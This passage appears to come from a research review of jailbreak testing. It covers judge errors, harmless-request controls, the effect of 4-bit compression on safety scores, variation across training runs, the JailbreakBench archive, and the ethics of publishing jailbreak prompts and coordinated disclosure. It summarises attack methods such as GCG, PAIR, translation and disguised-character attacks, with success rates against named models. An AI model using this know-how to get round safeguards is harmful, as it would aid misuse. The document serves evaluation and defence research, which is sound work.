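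The judge and the human labels also gave different harm rates for the same Qwen2.5-3B replies, 21.1% and 38.3% respectively. Much of the gap came from replies that the test cut off at 128 tokens, many of which opened like a refusal and then began to comply. The judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if it contained harmful content, while Kaya also counted one that had clearly begun to deliver it. The judge and Kaya disagreed on 27.9% of the cut-off replies and 12.9% of the others. One person did all the labelling, so the human figure isn't a gold standard either. JailbreakBench's default limit is only slightly higher, at 150 tokens, and raising the limit may avoid many of these disagreements.

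### What error rates can correct

A judge's error rates can vary between sets of answers, so rates measured on one set cannot always be used to correct scores on another. Maple and colleagues report that the combination of judges in the MLCommons benchmark passed 16.4% of hazardous answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as hazardous. If those rates had applied to the benchmark's own answers, the expected average score would have been at least 37.9%, even for models that never gave a harmful answer. Yet both of the benchmark's reported averages, with and without a jailbreak, were below 19%. The judges must therefore have flagged a much smaller share of safe answers on the benchmark than when their errors were measured, and correcting the averages with the published rates would give negative rates of harmful answers. Maple and colleagues advise against reading their unsafe-answer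 rates as precise figures and rely on comparisons with a fixed reference system, which is reasonable as long as the judges' errors are similar for every system.

Judge errors can reverse the ranking of attacks when some attacks cause more false alarms than others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. An attack with an ASR of 90% and a precision of 40% would drop to 36%, while one with an ASR of 60% and a precision of 80% would drop only to 48%. In one of the paper's cases, the attack with the highest reported ASR ranked lowest after the correction. That attack tries many variations and stops at the first flagged answer, so the judge has many chances to make a mistake. The correction can only lower a score, because it removes false alarms but doesn't add harmful answers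 that the judge missed. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request before counting a success.

### Harmless requests as a check on the judge

A tester can check a judge for false alarms without human labels by sending the model harmless requests, because any response the judge then labels a "successful jailbreak" is an error.

Zhang and colleagues ran this check on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench in plain text. Their binary judge, which labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, flagged 61% to 70% of the answers as jailbreaks. On the harmful requests, the share of answers it flagged was within one percentage point of the share that weren't refusals. They conclude that the judge mostly detects whether the model complied, and they report no attack success rates.

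The match on harmful requests is weak evidence by itself, because complying with a harmful request usually means giving a harmful answer. The result on harmless requests is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the judge will flag an answer with nothing harmful in it. Its verdict on a vague or useless answer to a harmful request therefore can't be trusted. The judge wasn't purely detecting compliance either, since the models answered 84% to 99% of the harmless requests and it flagged fewer than that.

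A score from this judge could be perfectly repeatable and still wrong, like one from the pattern-matching scorer whose errors Kadadekar's manual review found.

Tests with harmless requests also show a problem with refusal rates. Zhang and colleagues disguised harmful and harmless requests with look-alike characters and measured how often each model refused.

| Refusal rate | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Disguised, harmful | Disguised, harmless |
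|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused everything in the disguised format, harmful or not, while Qwen still separated many of the harmless requests from the harmful ones. A test with only disguised harmful requests would rank Llama as the safest of the four models, and would make Mistral appear far safer under attack than without it. Refusing all disguised text may be sensible, since few people write that way for innocent reasons, though Zhang and colleagues take no position on this. But a tester who sees only the 99% refusal rate can't tell whether Llama is distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or refusing all disguised text.

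Part of the effect comes from how the test presents the request. The disguised requests came with a sentence announcing the disguise. When the researchers put the same sentence around plain text, Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%, while Qwen's rose only from 11% to 12%. The pattern also depends on the disguise, since with a second one Llama refused only 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones.

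The harmless requests can also reveal improvements. Across the training stages of the Tülu model, refusals of disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, which, as noted earlier, was not a statistically significant change. Over the same stages, refusals of disguised harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%. The model became clearly better at telling the two apart, but judged on the harmful requests alone, it would have seemed unchanged or slightly worse.

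Small models may also fail to understand a disguised request. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, sent 300 harmful requests to five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, first in plain text and then in six altered forms. The labels distinguished safe responses from failures to understand, such as when Mistral 7B answered an encoded request about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. Harmful answers fell from 22.87% on plain requests to 0.13% on encoded ones, mostly because the models misunderstood the encoded requests. Of the 343 plain requests that had received a harmful answer, 299 led to a misunderstanding once encoded and only 34 to a safe response.

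Under a two-way label of "harmful" or "not harmful", all of those misunderstandings would count as safe responses. The exact share of misunderstandings is uncertain because the automated judge applied the label "failure to understand" more often than a human annotator did. Maddula also included no harmless control requests, so the study can't show whether the models would misread any text in that form.

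Zhang and colleagues list twelve faults they found in their own measurements, six of which made models look safer than they were. They suggest this happens because a broken safety test tends to show no successful attacks, and nobody looks for a bug when the result is good. Twelve faults from one project can't establish a general rule, but a low ASR deserves the same checks as a surprisingly high one.

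### Compressed weights

Many people run small models in compressed form, with each 16-bit weight rounded to one of 16 values (4 bits), which cuts the memory needed to about a quarter. The compressed copy is a slightly different model, so a published score for the original may not apply to it, even if the judge was perfect.

Kaya tested this on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using greedy decoding and 400 jailbreak prompts that had not been used to plan the test. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the prompts and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%. 54 prompts worked only on the original and 13 only on the copy, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.000001). The other two models showed no significant change on these prompts.

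The lower figure doesn't mean that compression made Llama safer, because the 4-bit copy refused more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%). Compression seems to have made the model more likely to refuse requests because of their style.

Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. Let *W* be a matrix of the original weights and *E* the error that rounding adds to it, so that the compressed model runs on *W* + *E*. Kaya built full-precision models with altered versions of *E*. One reversed the sign of *E* (*W* − *E*), others halved or doubled it, and six replaced it with a shuffled or random error of the same size. The table gives the change in Llama's compliance rate, in percentage points.

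| Change to the weights | Change in compliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | −10.3 | −14.0 to −6.2 |
| Half the 4-bit error | −5.8 | −9.2 to −2.2 |
| Twice the 4-bit error | −17.8 | −22.5 to −12.8 |
| 4-bit error with its sign reversed | +3.7 | −0.2 to +7.8 |
| Shuffled or random error (average of six) | −1.1 | −4.0 to +1.8 |
| 8-bit rounding | −1.3 | −3.8 to +1.0 |
| 4-bit rounding by another method (AWQ) | +1.0 | −3.0 to +4.8 |
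| 4-bit rounding by llama.cpp (Q4_K_M) | +2.5 | −0.8 to +6.0 |

The effect grows with the real error and appears to reverse when the error is reversed, while substitute errors of the same size but a different pattern have an average effect close to zero. This supports Kaya's conclusion that the specific pattern of rounding matters. But six substitute errors are a small sample for judging what a typical error of that size does, and their effects ranged widely, from −7.3 to +6.5 points. Two of the three shuffled errors lowered compliance by 6 points or more.

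The last two rows matter most to a tester. Three files that all count as 4-bit copies of Llama-3.2-3B can behave differently, so a paper should name the exact file and the program that compressed it. Checking that the compressed model still predicts ordinary text well isn't enough, because the half-sized error barely changed that measure, yet compliance fell by almost 6 points.

With the start of the reply forced, compressing the weights to 8 bits also changed the label on 3% to 10% of prompts, depending on the model, but left the overall rates about the same. Rerunning the original weights on the same computer gave identical text in every case Kaya checked. A claim that a particular prompt breaks a model may therefore be false for a compressed copy, even when the ASR is about the same.

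These results bear on Pal's comparison of model sizes because its small models had 4-bit weights. A 10-point shift couldn't explain the steep fall in ASR across the Llama models, but it could change the order of neighbouring sizes. Kaya studied only three models, with one reply per prompt. Kaya first found the Llama effect on a separate set of 200 prompts, then confirmed it on the 400. The study shows that a 4-bit copy can differ from its original, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

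### A second training run

Researchers often want to conclude more than that one model file is vulnerable to a particular set of prompts. They may want to credit a safety method, blame the training data or name the most dangerous attack. Those claims assume that another model trained the same way would give similar results.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* tests that assumption on 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. The models cover 25 collections of pretraining data, the general text from which a model first learns language. Each collection had three pretraining runs, which differed in their random starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers then gave every pretrained model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. Each final model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each at temperature 1.0, which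 gives a success rate for every prompt on every model.

The main measure is the correlation between two models' success rates across the prompts. With 20 answers per prompt, the rates are noisy, and even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. The paper corrects for this by dividing the raw correlation *r* by the reliability of the two sets of rates:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

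Here $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ show how well each model's rates agree with themselves when computed from separate halves of its answers.

| What differs between the two models | Corrected correlation | A prompt that nearly always works on one also does on the other | A lead of 10 to 20 points between two attack templates reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of safety-training examples | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
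| Pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Pretraining run and data | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Repeating the safety training hardly changed which prompts worked. Repeating the pretraining changed it noticeably, and switching to different data as well added little. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was still the best on the other in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. (Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, so some of these changes are sampling noise, but that noise affects both figures.)

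The random seed doesn't seem to cause the difference. The researchers repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, which kept the starting weights and the order of the data the same. The resulting models correlated at only 0.844 with the original model and with each other, much closer to the correlation between separate runs than between copies of one run. Small numerical differences between computations, like those that change greedy answers, apparently build up during training until they produce a different model.

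Much still carries over between training runs. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run with the same data. Fine details, such as which template ranks first or whether a given prompt nearly always works, don't carry over well.

The judge's errors make the absolute rates unreliable here too. The average success rate was 52.8% according to the judge but 27.8% after an audit against human labels, because the judge often missed refusals. The central finding held in a check on four models. With human labels, pairs from the same pretraining run still agreed more closely than pairs from separate runs, although the difference was smaller (0.156, against 0.203 with the judge's labels, both without the noise correction).

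None of this weakens the score of a released model such as Llama-3.1-8B, because everyone downloads the same weights and the score describes those weights. It matters when a paper generalises beyond them. If a team finds that one attack beats another by 15 points on a single model, the order could well reverse on a second model trained in the same way. Judging by these 150 models, a team that compares two collections of training data using one model for each will get the order of their average success rates wrong in 23.4% of cases. Three pretraining runs per collection would reduce the typical error in each average from 3.4 points to 2.0.

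Studies that compare two safety training methods do better to apply both to the same pretrained model, which removes differences in pretraining from the comparison. The result may still not hold for another pretrained model, so a second one is worth adding if the team has the resources.

The study sampled answers from models with at most 1 billion parameters, all from one family. Separate training runs of larger models may agree more closely, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment at 7 or 8 billion parameters, where a single pretraining run takes thousands of GPU hours. Greedy decoding is unlikely to make separate runs agree better on individual prompts, since it turns small differences in probability into opposite labels, but the study did not test this.

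## The case for publishing prompts and outputs in full

An attack success rate is an average of labels, and readers who see only the average have to trust whoever assigned the labels. If the researchers also publish every prompt and answer, readers can relabel the answers themselves. Chao and colleagues complained in 2024 that many jailbreak studies could not be reproduced because the researchers had withheld their prompts. They built JailbreakBench's public archive partly to give later studies "a stable basis of comparison".

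People who favour full release also argue that it adds little harm, because similar text is already public. The evidence for this claim is much weaker than the evidence for the scientific benefits.

### What changes when someone reads the answers

A request for a bakery's secret cake recipe can serve as a harmless stand-in for a harmful request. A model has instructions to keep the recipe secret, and a tester tries to talk the model into revealing it. The judge checks for phrases such as "I can't" and "I'm sorry" and counts any answer without one as a successful jailbreak.

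| Answer | Judge's label | Label after reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Certainly! Here is the secret recipe. Step 1: the secret recipe. Step 2: the secret recipe." | Success | Failure (empty) |
| "Please tell me the bakery's secret recipe." | Success | Failure (repeats the request) |
| "I'm sorry your last cake sank. Mix 200 g of flour with three eggs and..." | Refusal | Success |
| "I can't share that recipe." | Refusal | Refusal |

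The success rate is 50% by the judge's labels but would be 25% by a reader's. The judge's labels are also wrong about which answers succeeded, since the only answer that gives the recipe is labeled a refusal.

The mistake in the second row has happened on a large scale. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three models, the attack scored 96.0% with a judge that matched phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. It ranked first of eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers then read 50 of Vicuna-7B's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

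They conclude that judges can be compared fairly only if they score the same saved answers. Their own paper illustrates the need for this, because it says that all three judges used the same set of answers but also that the thesis it builds on doesn't fully specify which answers each judge received. A file of answers and verdicts would show whether the sets matched.

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still uses phrase matching as its main judge, which labels about 215,000 answers. The judge counts an answer as a successful jailbreak if it has at least ten characters, contains none of 30 refusal phrases and doesn't begin with an error message, so a line of gibberish would pass. The paper also reports results from a language-model judge, which reduces the risk of miscounting, but only someone with the answers can find out how many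 of the successes are empty. Reading a random 100 of the recorded successes would be enough to estimate the share of empty ones to within about 10 percentage points.

Readers can also apply a definition of success that the original researchers didn't use. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that some judges check for harmful content and others check whether the answer fulfils the request. Their verdicts can differ, since an offensive answer may be no help, and a neutrally worded one may help a criminal.

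In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter definition of success to answers that other teams had published and labelled successful. Their method splits an answer into steps, checks each step by web search, checks the order of the steps, and rates from 0 to 1 whether someone could follow them. A rating above 0.25 counts as a success. In three of four public datasets, between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled successes failed this test.

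The original labels aren't necessarily wrong, because a useless answer still shows that the model didn't refuse. Wu and colleagues offer their measure as a complement to the usual ones, and it also makes mistakes. It passed 42.2% of 154 answers that models had deliberately written to look harmful but be incorrect, while five other methods passed between 57.1% and 95.5%. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but nobody could debate the labels in a study that published only its score.

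The audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* classified incoherent answers separately and excluded them from the success rates. In a pilot run, an automated check for incoherence flagged six answers, none of which a human annotator had called incoherent. A script that filters out garbled text therefore can't replace reading a sample. Manual review was also needed to reduce Kadadekar's 63 apparent flips to 17.

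### Wrong templates, new defences and missing results

A wrong chat template often leaves signs in the answers. If the model finishes its reply and then writes the user's next question, the markers that separate the turns were probably missing or wrong. To confirm this, a reader needs the complete text that reached the model, including the system prompt and the markers, not just the user prompts. The sample record in JailbreakBench's archive has no field for the complete text, but a reader can reconstruct it using the templates that come with the project's code.

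Published prompts also let a team test a new defence on the exact text others used. Chao and colleagues, for example, took four sets of prompts that had been effective against undefended Vicuna-13B and sent them to the model behind each of three defences. SmoothLLM makes random changes to several copies of a prompt and combines the results. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. Erase-and-Check deletes parts of the prompt and runs a safety check on what remains.

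| Source of the prompts | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the request) | 69% | 55% | 69% | 0% |
| GCG (a search adds a computed string) | 80% | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| Hand-written template | 90% | 73% | 90% | 1% |
| Template with random search | 89% | 68% | 88% | 24% |

The perplexity filter stops nearly all of the GCG prompts, which contain strings of odd characters, but none of the PAIR prompts, which are in readable English. If each team had generated its own prompts, a low score might have meant only that the prompts were weak.

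These figures give a lower bound on the risk, as Chao and colleagues point out. An attacker who knows about a defence can design prompts to get past it, and a fixed set of old prompts can't test for that. The published prompts can show that a defence is inadequate, but a defence that withstands them still needs testing with new prompts.

Some defences depend on published prompts for their development. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) presents a defence for small models that examines their internal activations. Its developers took their jailbreak prompts from public datasets and a public GitHub repository.

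Full release also makes selective reporting harder. Chao and colleagues ask anyone who submits an attack for one prompt for each of 100 requests, on both Vicuna and Llama-2. Submitters must leave an empty entry for any request they have no prompt for, so readers can see the gap. Each record also gives the number of queries the attack used, so readers can tell a success on the first attempt from one on the thirtieth.

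However, an archive can't reveal runs that nobody submitted. A team could try an attack with 20 settings, submit complete transcripts for only the best one, and still make the attack look more effective than it is.

### What JailbreakBench releases

JailbreakBench's archive started with prompts from the four attacks in the table above. For each request, it stores the jailbreak prompt, the model's answer, the judge's label and the number of queries and tokens used. It also records each attack's settings and overall success rate. According to a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, each set has an MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it for almost any purpose. The archive was set up partly because websites where people collected jailbreaks had begun to go offline, and their prompts were lost.

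Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of the 100 harmful requests, took 18 from AdvBench, and took 27 from HarmBench and the competition that preceded it. They tried to exclude duplicates and requests that no text could fulfil, which they had found in older datasets. They describe success rates as relatively consistent across the three sources, though PAIR succeeded against Vicuna on 83% of the AdvBench requests and 58% of their own. They think such gaps come from an uneven mix of topics. Each request is labelled with its source and category, so readers can check this explanation.

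The standard settings are greedy decoding and a 150-token limit, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. Its verdicts matched the experts' 90.7% of the time and GPT-4's matched 90.3% of the time, a difference of about one example. But GPT-4's weights aren't public, it costs more to run, and its developer can change it. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time, so neither judge could have done much better.

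The 300 examples are public too, with the labels of all three experts, so anyone can use them to test another judge. Submitters may not use the benchmark's judge while they develop an attack, because they could end up with prompts that exploit its mistakes. Chao and colleagues also reserve the right to read submissions and flag those with many false positives. They can do this because prompts are "explicitly required" with every submission, according to JailbreakBench's website.

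Chao and colleagues found that, for some models, including Vicuna, success rates on the hosting service Together AI differed from those of local runs by up to 1 to 3 percentage points. With 100 requests, that is one to three labels, similar to the variation Zhang and colleagues found when they reran greedy tests. Chao and colleagues accept both kinds of run but prefer local ones, and they record the date and type of each submission's run. They describe the randomness of local runs as usually negligible. That is reasonable for an overall score, but the text can change a good deal between runs, so stored answers are a better basis for relabelling than fresh ones.

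### A published attack that stopped working

Publication may have helped a developer in at least one case. Chao and colleagues used GCG to compute strings on Vicuna and sent the same strings to two hosted OpenAI models. The attack succeeded on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 4% with GPT-4. After the release, its success rate on GPT models fell to the roughly 5% mentioned in the first section. Chao and colleagues think safety patches were probably the reason. GPT-4 was already at 4%, so nearly all of the fall must have been on GPT-3.5.

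The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. A fall of some 40 points is far larger than the usual variation on a hosted service, so something about the service had probably changed. But Chao and colleagues had also shared the prompts with leading AI companies before publishing, a practice known as coordinated disclosure (covered in the next section). If OpenAI did patch its models, it may have been responding to this private notice rather than the public release. A patch that blocks these particular strings may also fail against new strings from the same method.

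The episode gives a strong reason to keep the answers. Once a company changes a hosted model, outsiders can't rerun the old test, and the transcripts may be the only remaining evidence for a figure such as 47%.

With a small open-weight model like Vicuna, anyone can rerun the GCG prompts on the same weights years later. But publishing a jailbreak for such a model can only help developers improve later versions, not fix the copies people already have.

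### Use and maintenance in 2026

Researchers still use JailbreakBench's list of requests. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of how attacks and defences combine, chose the list because it is compact and widely adopted. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which tests a defence, includes it in its published test inputs. PyRIT, a toolkit for testing AI systems, has a function that loads it. At the end of May 2026, JailbreakBench's page on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face showed 30,200 downloads over an unstated period.

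Maintenance of JailbreakBench seems to have nearly stopped. The dataset on Hugging Face dates from September 2024. Ecosyste.ms lists the last change to the archive of prompts and answers as 6 November 2024, but it collected that information the same day and would have missed anything later. It lists the accompanying code as last changed in April 2025 and last released in June 2024. In early 2026, the software directory SourcePulse listed the code as inactive in its entry *jailbreakbench by JailbreakBench*.

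The list of requests has probably always had more users than the transcripts. Two months after the first release, Chao and colleagues cited six papers that used the list and two that used the archived prompts. The archive can remain useful as a record of old results without maintenance, but it is becoming dated as a test for new defences because its standard targets are Vicuna, Llama-2 and two early GPT models.

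### Whether publication adds much harm

In 2024, Chao and colleagues made an ethical case for publishing jailbreak prompts, which they said researchers were hesitant to release. They argued that the code for most attacks was already public, so malicious users could make their own prompts, and that people could find most of the information in the models' answers with a search engine. They also expected developers to make models safer by training them on the published prompts.

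The claim about code is easy to check for any given attack, though the paper doesn't count how many had public code. Even when the code is public, publishing the finished prompts saves an attacker work, and it saves much more with some attacks than with others. GCG needed 256,000 queries per request, which takes a graphics card and some skill, while anyone can paste a finished string into a chat window. The saving is smaller for PAIR, which needed an average of 34 queries per request on Vicuna.

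More recent work confirms that jailbreak prompts circulate widely. Jaiswal and colleagues took many of theirs from Reddit, online forums and GitHub, so someone who wants to jailbreak a small model doesn't need a research archive to find something to try. A newly published prompt could still be more effective than the ones already in circulation, and these examples don't show whether it would be.

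The argument for publishing the answers depends on the claim about search engines, which Chao and colleagues assert without a measurement. The claim is plausible for their list, given the models of 2024 and a limit of 150 tokens, which leaves little room for detail. Wu and colleagues' results offer some indirect support. Their method accepts a step only if web sources support it, so the steps it accepted were already public in some form. But a model may still save someone the effort of finding and combining those steps, and the method can't distinguish false steps from true but unpublished ones. A direct test would compare each released answer with what a person could find in, say, half an hour of searching.

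The claim about training had some support in 2024, since earlier research had trained models on jailbreak prompts. *GUARD-SLM* later presented a defence that relied on public prompts, though it doesn't show how much worse the defence would have been without them. For training, developers need prompts more than harmful answers, because they can pair each prompt with a refusal. The case for releasing prompts is therefore stronger than the case for releasing every answer. Consistent with this, *DoubtProbe* removes parts of some harmful replies from its published outputs. Maple and colleagues are more cautious and withhold the operational details of their attacks.

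### Whether defenders have less time

Another argument for release is that defenders have less time than attackers to rebuild a method from its description. An attacker needs only one prompt that works on one request and can keep trying for months, but a developer testing a model before launch needs prompts for many requests and from many attacks by a fixed date. If a paper withholds its prompts, a patient attacker can still rebuild the method, while the developer may have to launch without testing the model against it.

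Chao and colleagues' query counts support part of this argument. Rebuilding GCG's prompts for all 100 requests would take 25.6 million queries for each model, while an attacker interested in a single request needs a hundredth of that. With PAIR, the whole list takes only about 3,400 queries on Vicuna, which a defender could probably run within a day or so. Withholding the prompts therefore delays defenders a lot with GCG but very little with PAIR. However, PAIR samples its rewrites at random, so the rebuilt prompts would differ from the originals and the defender's results would not be directly comparable with the published ones.

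The claim about time is still unsupported, because these figures measure queries, not the days each side has. Publishing the prompts also saves attackers the work of rebuilding them. On this argument, release favours defenders only if most of the attackers who matter would have rebuilt the method anyway.

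## The case for withholding or restricting jailbreak text

People who favour withholding jailbreak text doubt that most misusers would rebuild a method from its description. Someone who wants to write one convincing scam message may give up after a few refusals, but could paste in a prompt that a paper prints in full. Researchers also can't take the text back once others have copied it, and nobody can fix the copies of a small model that people have already downloaded.

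Researchers who withhold jailbreak text usually still publish their methods and scores, and withhold some or all of the exact prompts and answers. Prompts and answers carry different risks, so a good reason to withhold one may not justify withholding the other.

### What ready-made wording adds

Pal's data give some idea of how much ready-made wording helps. Each of the twelve models received 400 plain harmful requests and then the same requests inside jailbreak templates from two public collections. On Gemini-2.5-Pro the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.8% to 9.4%, and on Mixtral-8x7B it rose from 6.0% to 41.0%. To compare models with such different starting points, Pal uses odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the templates multiplied the odds by

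$$\frac{0.094/0.906}{0.018/0.982} \approx 5.7$$

Across the twelve models, the multiplier ranged from 5.7 to 18.1. The study used only existing templates, so anyone could have had the same gain by copying them. But the multipliers for the safest models are uncertain, because a judge that wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless answers would account for Gemini-2.5-Pro's entire baseline.

These figures compare a template with no template, but the effect of publishing one more prompt depends on how well the public ones already work. Suppose someone seeking a harmful answer has 20 public prompts, each with a 10% chance of getting it. If the chances are independent, at least one will work with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A new prompt with a 50% chance of success raises this by only 6 points. If each of the 20 old prompts has just a 1% chance, at least one works about 18% of the time, and the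 new prompt adds 41 points. Real prompts often fail on the same requests for the same reason, in which case a prompt of a different kind adds more than this calculation suggests. Withholding is therefore most useful for prompts that work on requests where known prompts fail, and does little for variations on a familiar template.

A prompt that jailbreaks a small model may also work on other models, so the harm from publishing it isn't limited to what the small model can do. The danger depends heavily on the target, since the strings that Chao and colleagues computed on Vicuna carried over well to GPT-3.5 but hardly at all to GPT-4.

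A jailbreak for a downloaded model keeps working for as long as people use that file, because no company can block it on their copies. The model's abilities also stay the same, which somewhat limits the damage.

### Answers carry a different risk

If a harmful answer contains correct instructions for something dangerous, anyone can follow them without access to a model, even after the model that produced them has been patched. A jailbreak prompt, by contrast, works only on a model that is vulnerable to it.

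A template may work for hundreds of requests, while an answer serves only one. Wu and colleagues also found that many answers counted as successes are useless, and small models give more muddled replies than large ones. The risk from answers is therefore concentrated in a few correct ones on severe topics, and finding these takes expertise. This is a problem for researchers who have experts check the answers, because a misuser could use a public file that marks the correct instructions to find them without that expertise.

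Withholding a small open-weight model's answers protects less than it seems to if the prompts are public, because anyone with the prompts, the model file and the settings can generate the answers again. Under greedy decoding they will often get the same text, as Larsen did for most prompts with Llama 3.1 8B. Withholding still stops people who lack the skill or the graphics card, and it keeps the text out of search results. It also hinders scientific checking less than it would for a hosted model, since other researchers can regenerate the answers too. Researchers who want to keep a small model's harmful answers from a determined person would have to restrict the prompts as well.

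### What researchers have chosen to withhold

Recent papers differ in what they withhold. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a study of three large commercial models, withholds the exact prompts that produced jailbreaks, on the grounds that precise wording could give misusers "operational uplift" without enough benefit to research. It names the general strategies behind the prompts, which earlier work had already described, and invites researchers to ask the author for the rest. It also withholds the descriptions of two of its five harmful tasks but offers summaries to verified AI safety researchers.

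It is unclear whether outsiders can read the answers from that release. The abstract says that everything except the attack prompts is public, but the ethics section says that the generated content was not distributed. The paper also lists the fine-tuned model that wrote the attacks among its released tools. If people can download that model, withholding its prompts does little to stop anyone with the hardware to run it.

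Pal releases aggregate counts, the judge's labels and arrays of the models' internal activations, but withholds the models' answers. This suits a study whose prompts all came from public collections. Pal acknowledges that the tables could still direct an attacker to the weakest models, but judges that the benefit to people who have to choose a model is greater. That seems right, because a company choosing between two 3-billion-parameter models can't make a safe choice without such a table, while an attacker can find a weak model by trying a few.

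*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, April 2026) publishes part of its jailbreak text and withholds the rest. The paper keeps the structure of the prompts but removes the harmful examples, and it cuts the model's answers to two or three steps each. The most sensitive answer, about weapons, is also paraphrased, with dimensions and materials removed. Polyakov and Kuznetsov gave OpenAI the full technical details before publication, and they offer full outputs on request for legitimate research. They concede that hiding the method would bring only limited security, because anyone with ordinary access to the model can carry out the attack. Their edits are mainly meant to limit the harm the answers could do.

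The tension between transparency and restriction predates these papers. GPTFuzzer, a 2023 study of automated jailbreaks, argued for transparency but shared its templates only with people who had verified academic email addresses. JailbreakBench chose full release a year later.

### Telling the developer first

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between publishing at once and never publishing. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw reports it to the vendor before publishing anything. They usually agree on a publication date, the vendor prepares a fix, and the publication tells users how to protect themselves. Speed matters because attackers read disclosures too. The paper cites a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers used more than half of widely exploited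 flaws within a day of disclosure.

For language models, Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. They examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found none that reported doing this. Of the 80, 41 did not discuss ethics. The sample does not represent current jailbreak research well, because its search terms covered other kinds of attack and many of the papers tested older models such as BERT. Some authors may also have notified a developer without mentioning it. But the result shows that the practice was not established in the field's main venues by 2024.

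The notice period assumes that the developer can fix the problem. With ordinary software, the vendor writes a patch and users install it. Fixing a weakness in a language model may require expensive retraining, and retraining an open-weight model doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded. A report can still help, because the developer can train a safer successor, companies that host the model can add a filter, and people who run it themselves can decide whether to switch. Lent and colleagues therefore advise a best-effort attempt to alert the developer or the platform that distributes the model. For a model from a small group, they suggest opening an issue on its GitHub or Hugging Face page or emailing the researchers who introduced it.

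Lent and colleagues also discuss what to do when there is nobody left to notify, using a thought experiment from an earlier paper on security ethics. In it, researchers find a flaw in a medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Telling the public respects the patients' right to know about the risk, but it also frightens people who can do nothing about it. Lent and colleagues report that different moral theories support different answers. In practice, security researchers sometimes tell only an emergency response team or a trusted group.

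Like the implant, an abandoned language model will not be fixed, but its users can usually switch to another model. To decide whether to switch, they need to know roughly how weak the model is, but they don't need the exact prompts. For open-weight models, this is a good argument for publishing the finding promptly and deciding separately whether to release the jailbreak text.

Disclosure also takes more work as a study grows. Pal's twelve models came from six developers, so notifying them all would have meant six separate conversations, and a test of 50 models could need many more. Lent and colleagues point out that researchers can automate experiments but not this kind of personal contact. A study that only reruns public templates has less reason to notify anyone. Owiredu-Ashley notified no vendors, reasoning that the strategies were already well known and the study had found no new technical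 flaw.

### What developers accept, and how they reply

Disclosure works only if someone reads the report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI problems. Among companies that build general-purpose models, only 8% lacked a channel and 48% mentioned AI problems.

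Many vendors run bug bounties, which pay for valid reports, but jailbreaks often don't qualify. The table shows how often vendors' policies accepted or excluded five kinds of AI problem.

| Problem | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (stealing a model's parameters or design) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions in the model's input) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
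| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented information) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Google's policy excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that a complete fix may be infeasible. The first reason would exclude nearly any jailbreak of a downloaded model, because every session on it is the user's own. OpenAI excluded some AI problems because it could not fix them directly, and Meta excluded some because they "cannot consistently be reproduced". A tester can partly answer Meta's objection by giving the exact model file, settings and greedy output, at least for a model that both sides can run.

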